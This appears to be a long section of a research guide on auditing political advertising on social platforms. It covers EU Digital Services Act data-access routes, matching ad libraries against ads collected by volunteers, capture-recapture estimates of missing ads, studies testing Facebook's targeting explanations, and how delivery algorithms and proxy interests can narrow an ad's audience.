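| What it covers | Data that anyone can see on the service | Data that only the company holds |
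| Who qualifies | Independent researchers who disclose their funding and can protect the data | Researchers who also belong to a research organisation and promise free publication |
| Who handles the application | The platform | The regulator in the platform's EU home country |
| In force since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Both routes are only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections and fundamental rights. The data must also be necessary and proportionate, according to the European Commission's *DSA data access for researchers* (2025). Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that researchers using Article 40(12) don't need to belong to an institution and can live outside the EU. They cite the Commission's decision against X, in which the Commission also found that a contractual ban on collecting public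 data contradicts this article. A qualified researcher can therefore scrape without asking first, but may have to prove her eligibility if the platform blocks her.

X has rejected about three-quarters of researchers' access applications, while TikTok has approved about the same share, according to tracking reported on the research blog snurb.info. The figures rely partly on researchers' own reports. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for improving access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

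Article 40(12) would probably have helped the NYU team if its research had concerned risks in the EU. The ad library is public, so Facebook would struggle to justify cutting off a qualified researcher as it did in 2021. The article protects the extension much less, because although an ad may be in the public library, only the volunteer can see that it appeared in her feed at a particular time with a particular explanation. Platforms and researchers still dispute what counts as public.

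The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the rules for access to company-held data. The regulator in the platform's home country (Ireland for most of these companies) has 80 working days to decide on an application. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the date and conditions of access. The platform can ask for changes on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would endanger security or confidential information. Commercial concerns may lead to stricter conditions, but they don't automatically justify refusal.

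If the platform loses that argument, it can propose mediation, which the regulator may decline. The platform has 5 working days to propose it, the parties have 20 to begin and the mediation can last 40. With the initial 80, the process can take 145 working days, or 29 weeks, not counting holidays, extensions or the time spent on the platform's first objection. An auditor who wants data by the start of October should therefore apply by February.

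A volunteer archive can strengthen an application for platform data. Researchers who request data that is also available elsewhere have to justify the request, for example with evidence that the other source is unreliable. Volunteers' copies of ads missing from the ad library would be such evidence. The regulation also limits how much platforms can restrict analysis of their data, partly so that researchers can combine it with their own.

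### The first applications

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a failed application for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including internal moderation guidelines and records of reported posts. The researchers applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, finding fault on five of seven points.

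One fault in the application was that the researchers had not proved they were eligible, although they worked full-time at two Dutch universities. Their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator, and they had said too little about their independence, data security, choice of data and time frame, and publication plans. They had expected Dutch law to apply, but the whole procedure fell under Irish law and the Dutch regulator's opinion was not binding. They advise treating the application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

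Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, including some on advertising transparency and AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had still approved no applications, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

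A researcher who thinks a platform is breaking the rules may have to wait for the authorities to act. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but EU case law has not settled whether individuals can enforce the Act in court themselves.

### Do these rights reach targeting data and chatbots?

In principle, Article 40(4) covers targeting data. The preamble to the 2025 regulation gives examples of what researchers can request, including data on ad targeting and profiling, records of what individual users saw, and results of the platform's own experiments. For the hospital ad, such records could distinguish the audience Ellen Marsh chose from the users Facebook showed the ad to. A preamble guides how regulators read the law but doesn't create a right, so applicants still have to show why they need the data.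 An American state senate race would not qualify on its own, because the research has to concern a risk in the EU. Article 40(12) is unlikely to cover targeting data, because the public can't see it.

The position of chatbots is less clear. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties are due to apply by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It based this on ChatGPT's web search, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations never use web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but they treat the question as open.

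OpenAI will have to publish a repository of the ads it carries and accept applications from vetted researchers. An application to study how ChatGPT chooses ads beside search results looks reasonably secure. An application to study sales pitches within ordinary conversations would depend on the unsettled argument about related systems. Article 40(12) offers little help with either, because other people can't see a private conversation. Researchers have no rights under Article 40 for chatbots that the Commission has not designated.

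AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is testing a related case. In the first week of the new rules, it requested data on how many people still visit websites after reading the AI summaries in Google Search. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the group as already using vetted access, but AlgorithmWatch had announced only a request, and Weller later reported no approvals.

### What to arrange before launch

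A lawyer should read the platform's terms, the extension's permissions and the consent form before anyone installs the software. The project should agree in advance who would answer a demand like Facebook's and who would pay for a legal defence. If no university or newsroom will take on those responsibilities, joining an existing collector is safer than launching a new one. A team planning an Article 40(4) application should also have its employment records and security documents in a language the deciding regulator accepts.

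**Separate accounts.** A partner at another institution should have its own access to the ad library and download the relevant part every week. If the team that runs the extension is banned, the project will still have the earlier downloads and can continue them. Spare accounts for the same team would not help much, since Facebook acted against the project's operators as well as its pages.

Someone should check the number of active volunteers, the ads per volunteer, and the shares of ads that are political and that come with explanations every day, and repeat the count by eye at least weekly. Days when the collector was broken should be archived as missing data, not as zeros. If a collector records 600 political ads in a 30-day month but was broken for ten days, the average is 30 a day, whereas counting the broken days as zeros would give 20.

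The right second data source depends on what is most likely to fail. If the platform blocks automated clicks, volunteers can still open the ad explanations by hand and send screenshots. Fifty people doing this for five ads each a week would supply 250 explanations a week, enough to keep following the largest campaigns. If the extension stops recognising ads, screen recording on phones or a few test accounts can supply some of the missing data. Volunteers can request their own chatbot records under EU data protection law, whether or not the Commission has designated the service. An Article 40(4) application is worth making if the project qualifies, but none has been approved in almost a year, so the audit should be able to finish without it.

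## Checking the platform's ad library against the volunteers' ads

Facebook's ad library omits political ads that Facebook did not recognise as political, and the volunteers' archive contains only ads they saw. An auditor can compare the two to identify ads missing from the library and estimate how many ran in total.

### Matching the two lists

The library entries and the volunteers' ads have to cover the same place and dates. Suppose volunteers in Ellen Marsh's state recorded the political ads they saw on Facebook throughout October. The auditor needs every library entry for an ad that ran in the state on any day that month, including ads that began in September. Facebook's library keeps political ads for seven years but removes other US ads when they stop running. The auditor should therefore look up each ad within a day or so of a volunteer first seeing it, and again two weeks later in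 case Facebook has since labelled it as political.

If the library and the volunteers' records use the same identification number for an ad, matching is easy. Otherwise the auditor can compare the advertiser's name, the text and the image, as they would to group versions of an ad. Matching by number alone can overlook versions missing from the library, because a platform may file several versions under one number. If a volunteer saw "Your emergency room is closing" and the library entry shows only "Our county will lose 400 jobs", the library holds the ad but not the version she saw. An audit of tailored ads should count matching ads and matching versions separately.

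Coders then have to decide which of the volunteers' ads are political. They should do this without knowing which ads are in the library, since they might be tempted to treat a missing ad as a discovery. If the audit is testing whether Facebook follows its own rules, they should use Facebook's definition, though some ads will still be disputed. In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022), three researchers applied Facebook's definition to 300 ads that Facebook had flagged as political and could not agree on 23% of them. Some of the difficult ads touched on politics only by accident, such as a house listing with a candidate's yard sign in the picture.

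If a search of the library doesn't find a volunteer's ad, the auditor has to check by hand, because the ad may still be there. Mozilla's *Data Collection Log* (2019) describes an attempt to download Facebook's political ads before that year's European elections. Mozilla searched for 1,000 common English words and pooled the results. In 33% of cases, an ad that contained a word had not come up in the search for that word. One search across all 28 EU countries returned 6,449 different ads, while separate searches for each country returned 130,936.

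It therefore makes sense to search by advertiser as well as by text, and to repeat the search on another day. Some unmatched items may be friends' posts that the collector copied by mistake. Others may come from news publishers that Facebook exempts from declaring political ads.

### What ProPublica and the Brazilian monitor found

ProPublica found a gap in the library within minutes of its launch in May 2018. Just after Facebook announced the library, a volunteer saw an ad from the Washington State Democratic Party criticising the Republican congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers, but ProPublica could not find the ad there. Katie Harbath, Facebook's director of politics and government outreach, expected further gaps, saying, "We'll likely miss ads when they aim to persuade."

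In January 2019, ProPublica reported that four groups were running ads that had not appeared in the library. One, an electoral reform group, was targeting Bernie Sanders supporters. After ProPublica asked about the ads, Facebook cancelled them and said it was investigating why it had not classified them as political. These cases prove that the library had gaps, but we can't use them to estimate the share of political ads it missed, because ProPublica did not report how many ads it had looked up.

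Silva and colleagues used their Brazilian monitor to estimate how many of the ads their volunteers saw were political but undeclared. They took the Portuguese-language ads from the official campaign period, 16 August to 28 October 2018, and removed repeated texts and the ads they had used to train their classifier. The classifier marked 835 of the remaining 38,110 ads (2.2%) as political. These came from 577 advertisers, and none carried the official election label, so their sponsors had not declared them to Facebook.

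The researchers checked 300 of the 835 ads by hand and found 19 that were not political and two that were unclear. One of the 19 was an ice cream shop's ad that presented its products as candidates. If the error rate was the same across all 835, about 780 were political. The hand check was important because the classifier's 1% false-alarm rate in testing would have implied about 370 mistakes, almost half of the 835.

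Silva and colleagues also searched for the 835 texts among 100,778 ads they had downloaded from Facebook's library for the same period. They found only 34, which suggests that some advertisers declared one copy of an ad and not another. Ninety of the undeclared ads, from 53 advertisers, contained the wording or tax number that Brazilian election law requires, so these advertisers were evidently not hiding from the public, even though they had not declared the ads to Facebook.

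Brazilian law allowed only parties and politicians to run political ads during the campaign, so other advertisers had more reason to avoid attention. The hand-checked sample included 21 openly political ads from 12 of these other advertisers. Nine of the ads came from Sou da Paz, an NGO that campaigns against gun violence.

About 2% of the ads the extension collected were political and undeclared. Of the 835 political ads it collected, 34 (4%) were in the library. That 4% does not show what share of all Brazil's political ads the library held, because the extension could not recognise officially labelled ads and so skipped almost everything the library contained.

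### Estimating how many ads ran

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two lists of ads. Suppose volunteers record 500 political ads, the library holds 4,000 for the same state and month, and 400 ads are in both. The library then has 400 of the 500 ads that volunteers saw, so its estimated coverage is 80%. If it also has 80% of the ads they did not see:

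total ads = volunteers' ads × library's ads / ads in both = 500 × 4,000 / 400 = 5,000

Together the two lists contain 4,100 different ads, which leaves an estimated 900 that neither holds.

With 500 ads, sampling error alone means the true coverage could be anywhere from about 76.5% to 83.5%, and the total from about 4,800 to 5,200. Matching errors can shift these estimates more. If the auditor misses 40 matches, the estimated coverage falls to 72% and the total rises to about 5,560.

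The calculation assumes that an ad's chance of being in the library is independent of its chance of reaching a volunteer. Small ads violate this assumption because they reach few volunteers and often come from local groups that Facebook is worse at recognising. Le Pochat and colleagues found that Facebook missed at most 0.17% of ads from well-documented federal and state campaigns. When they added smaller and more local US political advertisers, the figure was 0.96%.

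The effect can be large, as in this invented example:

| Audience | Ads that ran | In the library | Seen by volunteers | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4,000 | 3,300 | 480 | 396 |
| Small | 3,500 | 700 | 20 | 4 |
| All | 7,500 | 4,000 | 500 | 400 |

The auditor knows only the last three figures in the bottom row. These are the same as before, so the auditor again estimates that 5,000 ads ran and that the library holds 80% of them. In fact, 7,500 ran and the library holds 53%. Most of the missing ads had small audiences, so neither list was likely to include them.

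Separate estimates for large and small ads would give the right totals, 4,000 and 3,500. But the estimate for small ads depends on just four matches. With six matches it would be about 2,300, and with two, 7,000. The auditor also can't sort the missing ads by audience size, because the audience figures come from the library. A rough substitute is to sort them by advertiser, separating candidates from local groups and unknown pages.

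It is usually safest to treat the estimated total as a minimum. But if the collector tends to skip ads that are in the library, as in Brazil, the total will be far too high. Even if nobody trusts the total, the 80% is useful because it is the share of the volunteers' political ads that a member of the public could have found in the library.

### How many ads the volunteers miss

The volunteers' chance of recording an ad depends mostly on how many people see it. If N of a platform's M users see the ad and the project has n volunteers chosen at random, then:

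chance that at least one volunteer records the ad = 1 − (1 − N/M)^n

ProPublica had about 16,000 volunteers in January 2019. With that many volunteers among 200 million users, the chances are:

| People who see the ad | Chance that a volunteer records it |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 8% |

To have an even chance of recording the ad that 1,000 people see, the project would need about 139,000 volunteers.

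These figures are optimistic because they hold only if every volunteer is active and the collector never fails. If volunteers see half their ads on phones that the collector can't reach, 16,000 volunteers are equivalent to about 8,000, and the chance of catching an ad shown to 10,000 people drops to 33%. Volunteers are also not a random sample, so they are more likely to catch ads aimed at people like themselves.

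Tailoring makes the volunteers less likely to record each version of an ad. If a campaign shows one ad to 100,000 people, the 16,000 volunteers will almost certainly record it. If AI turns that ad into 100 versions with 1,000 viewers each, the volunteers will almost certainly record at least one version, but only about eight in total. The library is then the better source for the campaign's wording, provided that it keeps every version. Researchers can test this by searching the library for the versions the volunteers recorded.

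### An audit of Facebook's library without volunteers

Le Pochat and colleagues avoided the gaps in volunteers' collections by gathering ads from the library itself. The library's website showed every ad a page was currently running, whether or not Facebook considered it political, so an undeclared political ad stayed visible until it stopped running. Their software tried to check each page's ads daily from July 2020 to February 2021, and rechecked each ad 14 days after first finding it. They collected 4.2 million political and 29.6 million other ads from 215,030 pages.

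The researchers could count missed ads without judging each one, because Facebook requires politicians and parties to declare their ads whatever the subject. They identified the pages of politicians and parties from election registers, curated lists and the categories that pages had chosen for themselves. These pages ran 116,963 ads that they did not declare and Facebook did not detect within the 14 days.

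The library's completeness depended almost entirely on advertisers declaring their own political ads. Of 122,973 ads that these political pages failed to declare, Facebook caught 6,010, or 4.9%. The pages declared most of their ads, so the ones Facebook missed made up only 4.5% of their political ads worldwide and 0.96% in the United States. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* reports much higher shares of missed ads in Malaysia (45%), North Macedonia (37%) and Argentina (34%).

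Facebook also flagged many ads as political that were not. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes one for new cars from a Ford dealer in Las Vegas. In the sample of 300 flagged US ads, the researchers judged 55% to be non-political, agreed that 22% were political, and disagreed about the other 23%. They assumed that the US error rate applied worldwide, which gives 40,191 wrong decisions and 32,487 right ones among all 72,678 ads that Facebook had flagged. This split favours Facebook because it counts the disputed ads as correctly flagged.

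Facebook made the wrong decision on 83% of the undeclared ads that either it or the researchers considered political, counting both the ads it missed and those it wrongly flagged. The figure leaves out the millions of commercial ads that Facebook rightly ignored and the political ads that it rejected before they ran, so it is not an error rate for all ads.

The false alarms also affect capture-recapture. If the auditor's 4,000 library entries include car ads, the estimate of 5,000 political ads will be too high. Coders should therefore check a sample of the library's ads as well as the volunteers' ads.

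The study could follow only pages that had already appeared in Facebook's reports on political advertisers, so it would have missed any front group that Facebook had never caught. The researchers also missed 24.8% of the political ads that they later found through Facebook's data interface, partly because the website would not load more than 7,800 ads from one page. They had to assume that the website showed every ad that was running. Le Pochat and colleagues suggest that volunteers' ads could partly test this assumption.

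### Article 39 and its enforcement

Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to publish a library of all the ads they show, so these libraries no longer have to depend on deciding which ads are political. Each ad must stay in the library until a year after it was last shown, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA*. The library must be reliable, and users must be able to search it by several criteria at once. Each entry must include the ad's content and dates, its sponsor and payer, the main criteria for including or excluding people, and the number of people reached.

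*Advertising Transparency Under the EU Digital Services Act* (Prescott, 2026) describes failed attempts by Amazon and the companies behind the adult sites Pornhub and XVideos to have these duties suspended. Amazon argued that a public library would reveal its advertisers' best strategies to competitors. The court found too little evidence of irreparable harm and noted that advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue. XVideos' owner said it depended entirely on advertising, but it lost because it did not provide figures showing that its business was at risk. These rulings decided only whether to suspend the duties temporarily, but they kept the libraries open while the companies pursued their cases.

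The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that one of the three breaches was that X's ad library was not transparent enough and did not give reliable access. X had 90 working days to correct this, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan, which also covers the ad library, and X has until January 2027 to carry it out. X's owner, Elon Musk, is trying to have the fine overturned, and the US government has said it will support him, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

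TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments, which the Commission accepted the same day. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports that TikTok promised to show each ad in full as it appears in users' feeds, including its links. TikTok also agreed to add new information within 24 hours, disclose targeting criteria and improve its search. The commitments last five years, according to MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026).

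TikTok has between two and twelve months to make the changes it promised, depending on the change. When the Austrian research institute ÖIAT checked in April 2026, it found none of them, though some deadlines had not yet passed.

### What the main libraries disclose

For *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), ÖIAT tested four ad libraries by finding ads in the platforms' feeds and then searching the libraries for them. None reliably returned every ad. Snapchat's did worst, missing most of the ads from the feed, although an update in April 2026 improved it significantly. ÖIAT did not publish the number of ads it looked up, so readers can use the results to rank the libraries but not to calculate their coverage rates.

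The table shows what ÖIAT found in the libraries' EU entries as of April 2026.

| Library | How to search | Targeting shown | Reach shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Keyword or advertiser | Age, gender and location | Exact, and broken down by age, gender and location |
| TikTok | Keyword or advertiser, but often without relevant results | Age, gender and country, with fields for interests, audience lists and interactions that are rarely filled in | Broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 |
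| Google | Advertiser or web address | Only whether demographics, location or context (such as search terms) played a part | Broad ranges, for one country at a time |
| Snapchat | Exact username | Age and gender | Exact |

The limited search in Google's ad library makes volunteers' ads especially useful. Someone who wants to find every ad about hospital closures can't search the library for "hospital", but can look up the advertisers whose ads volunteers have recorded.

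Advertisers can target people by far more than these fields show. In *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used the targeting summaries Meta publishes for political ads. They counted more than 19,000 interests, demographic traits and behaviours that political advertisers used on Facebook in the five weeks before the 2022 US midterms. If a company in the EU aimed a commercial ad at country music fans, the age, gender and location in Meta's library would not reveal it.

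The libraries contain even less information about AI. Article 39 does not require a platform to state whether AI made an ad, wrote different versions or chose who saw them, and ÖIAT's comparison includes no such field. When a political advertiser declares realistic AI-made content to Meta, the notice on the ad should also appear in the library, but the notice does not cover text a chatbot has reworded for different readers. Other libraries may not repeat an AI label users saw on the ad, so a volunteer's copy could be the only record of the label.

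Ad libraries also cover paid posts by influencers poorly. Meta, TikTok and Snapchat have separate sections for these posts, but ÖIAT found the sections practically unusable because creators rarely label their posts properly. Google has no such section. A collector that looks for the word "Sponsored" would probably miss the same unlabelled posts, so capture-recapture would not reveal the gap.

A platform may also remove ads from its library. ÖIAT cites a Reuters investigation of internal Meta documents as an indication that Meta deliberately removed fraudulent ads so that fraud would look less common to outside auditors. An independent copy of an ad, with the date a volunteer saw it, would be strong evidence that the platform had removed it.

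### After Meta and Google stopped political ads in the EU

The EU's law on political advertising, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), took full effect in October 2025. Among other things, it requires platforms to get users' explicit consent before using their personal data to target political ads. Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political ads in the EU instead, complaining that the rules were too difficult to apply.

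In September 2025, the Irish writer Liz Carolan reported that Google had also removed about seven years of EU political ads from its political archive. Under its seven-year rule, Meta should keep the last of its older EU political ads until 2032. Researchers who need those ads should still download them now, since Meta can change its rule.

Political advertisers may also keep running ads without declaring them. Facebook temporarily banned political ads after the 2020 US election. Le Pochat and colleagues found 1,018 pages that had run only declared political ads before the election and then ran 71,426 undeclared ads after it. The researchers did not check each of these ads, so some may not have been political, but Facebook could not rely on the ban to stop such advertisers.

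Under Article 39, an undeclared political ad in the EU should still have an ordinary library entry for a year after it last appears. But filtering for political ads would miss it, and to find it in Google's library, a user would already need to know the advertiser or its web address. The 2024 regulation also provides for an EU-wide archive of political ads (Sekwenz and Gsenger, 2025, *Mapping Compliance*), but this archive will not help with an ad that the platform has treated as commercial.

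Auditors in the EU should therefore look up every ad volunteers record, including those the platform treats as commercial, and let their own coders decide which are political. If 50 of the political ads have library entries and 10 do not, the auditors have found 60 failures to enforce the ban, and the 10 missing entries may also breach Article 39.

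## Working out who was targeted when the platform does not say

An ad library shows that an ad ran, but seldom why it reached one person and not their neighbour. The ad explanations that ProPublica's volunteers collected gave part of the answer.

In 2018, when New York proposed a cap on the number of Uber cars, the company ran Facebook ads arguing that it served people and areas that yellow cabs often avoided. Tobin and Merrill (2018) reported that Uber had aimed one of the ads at people who liked the Facebook page of the Black Lives Matter movement. Facebook's archive showed that Uber had spent at least $20,000 on the campaign, but not whom it had targeted. ProPublica similarly found that Nuclear Matters, the group that sponsored the nuclear power ad, had aimed it at people interested in veganism.

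Explanations can also show that an advertiser chose a broad audience. During the fight over Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, the liberal group Demand Justice targeted people interested in the Democratic Party, Obamacare or Heidi Heitkamp, a North Dakota senator whose vote was in doubt. Americans for Prosperity, on the other side, targeted anyone in North Dakota. A political consultant suggested to ProPublica that the state might be small enough to advertise to everyone there cheaply. All these findings depend on Facebook having described the targeting correctly.

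### Testing the explanations with known ads

An auditor who buys an ad knows its real targeting and can compare it with the explanation Facebook gives the people who see the ad. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues did this in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), using a browser extension that 35 volunteers, all colleagues or relatives, had installed. They ran 135 campaigns of bland holiday ads for Saarbrücken and Nice. To reach so few people, they bid about three times the price Facebook suggested and, in some campaigns, uploaded the volunteers' contact details among thousands of others. In 96 campaigns the ad reached at least one volunteer, yielding 254 explanations from 14 people.

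In 79 campaigns, the researchers required recipients to have two or three attributes, but Facebook's explanations never listed more than one. When two attributes were of the same kind, such as two interests, Facebook listed the more common one in all 52 explanations collected. A person targeted for liking both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) would learn only about the video games. When the kinds differed, Facebook chose demographic facts over interests, interests over uploaded contact lists, and contact lists over behaviour. It never mentioned that an advertiser had excluded a group.

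In The Conversation, the same research team described targeting volunteers by email address and adding "Photography" and "Facebook" as further criteria. Recipients learned only that they were interested in Facebook, an interest they shared with 1.3 billion other people. An advertiser targeting people on low incomes could therefore hide that choice by adding a very common interest. According to Quartz, Facebook responded that it aims to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews ads before publication. But a reviewer checking an ad against Facebook's policies has no obvious reason to object to a popular interest in the targeting.

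Some explanations also suggested targeting that the advertiser had not used. In 65 campaigns the researchers set no location, yet Facebook told every recipient that the advertiser might want to reach people living in or near the recipient's current location. Andreou and colleagues did not think this was deliberate. The false locations all came after the words "There may be other reasons", so an auditor should store the definite and tentative parts of an explanation in separate fields.

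Collecting explanations from several volunteers helps when an advertiser targets people who have either of two interests. When the researchers targeted ads this way, each recipient's explanation showed the interest that applied to her. So if Ellen Marsh, the candidate with the hospital ad, targets people interested in nursing or gardening, explanations from a nurse and a gardener will together reveal both interests. If she requires both interests, every volunteer's explanation will show only the more common one, so collecting more explanations won't reveal the other.

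### Explanations after Meta automated the choice of audience

Meta has changed the explanations since those tests. Pavón (2023) announced in *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* that they would now include topics drawn from the user's activity on and off Meta's services, which its machine learning models may use to select ads. The change began on Facebook and reached Instagram's Reels in April 2025. The explanations now have one section on the advertiser's choices and another on the user's activity. They are also no longer always limited to one attribute. An example from 2024 lists both "Food" and "Pizza" as interests.

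Advertisers have been making fewer choices for Meta to explain. Under Advantage+ audience, which Meta introduced in 2022, they can leave the targeting almost blank and let Meta's software find likely customers from past purchases, browsing and the behaviour of similar people. Meta now often treats any criteria they do enter as suggestions. Jon Loomer's *Detailed Targeting Is Mostly a Suggestion (And Other Updates)* describes how Meta made this automatic for campaigns with goals such as sales or link clicks. Meta has also withdrawn many narrow options and warned that ads still using them would stop running from 15 January 2026, according to The Keyword's *Meta to remove detailed targeting options in Ads Manager*. If an explanation lists veganism today, an auditor can't assume that everyone who saw the ad had shown an interest in veganism.

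In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) looked for the effect of this shift on explanations. They paid 201 Facebook users to submit ads with their explanations in three rounds about a week apart, and received 3,868 ads. Local ads, such as those for a nearby clinic or a house for sale, were the most informative because their sponsors would have little use for customers elsewhere. Facebook gave only generic reasons for 67% of these local ads, such as being over 18 and living in the United States. It cited an interest for another 17% and some activity, such as a visit to the advertiser's website, for 16%.

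A local clinic is unlikely to want to advertise to the entire country. Either Meta's software found the right town without instructions, or the clinic set a location that Meta left out of its explanation for the ad. Castleman and Korolova think AI-driven targeting is a likely cause but could not confirm it, because they had not bought the ads and Meta does not reveal which advertisers use Advantage+. In both cases, the explanation does not help researchers work out why that person saw that ad.

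The researchers also asked a random half of the participants to tell Facebook to show them less of a topic, either parenting or body weight control. The request made no statistically significant difference, but it may still have had an effect, because each person supplied at most 22 ads and the figures leaned slightly towards the request working. The share of parenting-related ads fell from 16.3% to 13.9% among people who had made the request and rose from 13.0% to 19.1% among the others.

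Other platforms' explanations deserve the same caution. Earlier research cited in *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found that TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. Those explanations were for recommended videos, and TikTok's ad explanations may be better or worse. *Behind the Feed* (2026) catalogued 210 labels, explanations and similar notices on six social media platforms. It found that they often make a platform's decisions easier to understand but seldom let users verify them.

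### How a broad audience becomes a narrow one

Suppose Ellen Marsh asks Facebook to show the hospital ad to any adult in her state, with no other targeting, such as by age, gender or interest. She also sets a budget and a goal, such as getting as many clicks as possible.

Each time an adult in the state opens Facebook, the software predicts how likely that person is to respond to the ad. It then holds an auction among all the ads she could see. The highest bid doesn't always win, because Facebook favours ads that it considers relevant to the viewer. In simplified form:

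score = bid for a click × predicted chance of a click + a bonus for quality

Say Marsh bids $2 and all the ads have the same quality, so the bonus can be ignored. The software predicts a 3% chance of a click from a retired nurse and 0.5% from a student, which gives scores of 6 cents and 1 cent. If the best rival ad scores 4 cents with both, the nurse sees Marsh's hospital ad and the student sees the rival's.

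The software then updates its predictions based on the results. If the nurse clicks, its predictions for people like her go up, and the ad wins more auctions among them. Students hardly ever see the ad, so the software gets much less data about them, and a prediction that was too low for them may stay too low. After a week, most viewers could be retired women, although Marsh never asked for them and may not know this.

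Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this in *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) by running their own political ads. They spent about $13,700 on ads for Bernie Sanders, ads for Donald Trump and neutral ads encouraging people to vote. Most of the partisan ads were near-copies of real ones. Within each experiment, all the ads had the same audience, budget and timing, so neither the targeting nor competition from other advertisers could explain a difference between them.

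Facebook told advertisers where their viewers were but not their politics, so the researchers divided North Carolina's media markets into two sets and uploaded the names of registered Democrats from one set and registered Republicans from the other. A viewer in Charlotte, for instance, had to be a Democrat. They then repeated the experiment with the parties swapped so that they would not mistake regional differences for political ones.

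The table adds figures from a separate experiment, in which they targeted people whom Facebook itself had classed as conservative.

| Measure | Sanders ad | Neutral ad | Trump ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats among the North Carolina voters reached | 69% | 47% | 39% |
| Conservative users reached on the first day | 4,772 | 6,584 | 7,588 |
| Cost of 1,000 exposures among conservative users | $15.39 | $12.65 | $10.98 |

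It cost 40% more to show conservatives the Sanders ad than the Trump ad. For liberals, the Trump ad cost more to show. After a week of trying to reach everyone in the audience, the Trump ad had reached 21,792 conservatives and the Sanders ad 17,964, so spending more money and time narrowed the gap but did not close it.

People's reactions could have caused some of this, if conservatives ignored the Sanders ad and Facebook's software responded by showing it to them less. The researchers ruled this out as the full explanation by running three ads that looked identical to users. Each was a neutral call to register to vote, and everyone who clicked went to the same official website. But when Facebook's software inspected the linked pages, the researchers' server showed it the Trump campaign's page for one ad, the Sanders campaign's page for another and a neutral page for the third. Delivery was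 still skewed, and reaching the same number of conservatives cost 1.5 times as much for the ad that Facebook connected with Sanders as for the one it connected with Trump.

Ali and colleagues found no significant skew among people who had donated to the two campaigns, perhaps because Facebook had too little information about those individuals' politics. The skew also tended to be smaller in larger audiences. The researchers could measure only their own ads in 2019, and Meta has since changed its delivery software. Their results establish that the platform can split an audience by politics without any request from the advertiser, but not how much it does so for a given campaign today.

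Meta (2025) later announced that it would also use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise ads from 16 December 2025. More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI at the time. According to Swipe Insight's *Meta Uses AI Interactions to Personalize Ads and Content Recommendations*, Meta does not use what people say about politics, religion, health or ethnicity, and uses WhatsApp chats only from people who have linked WhatsApp to their other Meta accounts.

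Those exceptions ought to cover a chat about a hospital closure, but not one about moving house to be near an elderly parent, even though that chat might predict an interest in the same ad. A volunteer's browser extension would copy the ad but record nothing about the chat. The activity section of the explanation might mention a related topic, but the auditor would not know whether that topic came from the chat, a liked page or a visit to an estate agent's website.

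### Targeting a group without naming it

An advertiser can usually reach a particular political or ethnic group without openly asking for it. Facebook withdrew its "multicultural affinity" categories in August 2020, and in January 2022 it removed options that referred to causes, organisations or public figures connected with race, religion, health or politics. Uber would probably now need another way to reach supporters of Black Lives Matter. It might use a proxy, an innocent-looking criterion that is closely correlated with membership of the group. For example, most Facebook users interested in country music are white, and most interested in R&B are Black.

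The name of an interest category is a poor guide to which group it is a proxy for. Sapiezynski and colleagues found that Facebook attributed an interest in *The Breakfast Club*, a 1985 film, mainly to Black users, and they suspect it had confused the film with a radio show of the same name. Such a mistake doesn't matter to an advertiser, who only needs the people in the category to resemble one another.

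The researchers therefore measured each interest instead of judging it by its label. They took lists of people who all belonged to one party or one race and used Facebook's advertising tools to see how common each interest was on each list. This required no ads and no payment. Suppose 12% of the Republicans and 3% of the Democrats on two lists of equal size have an interest. The potential audience for an ad aimed at that interest would be 12 / (12 + 3), or 80%, Republican. As a check, the researchers looked at which Facebook pages were popular among people with each interest and compared them with existing ratings of websites' political leanings. The two methods agreed closely.

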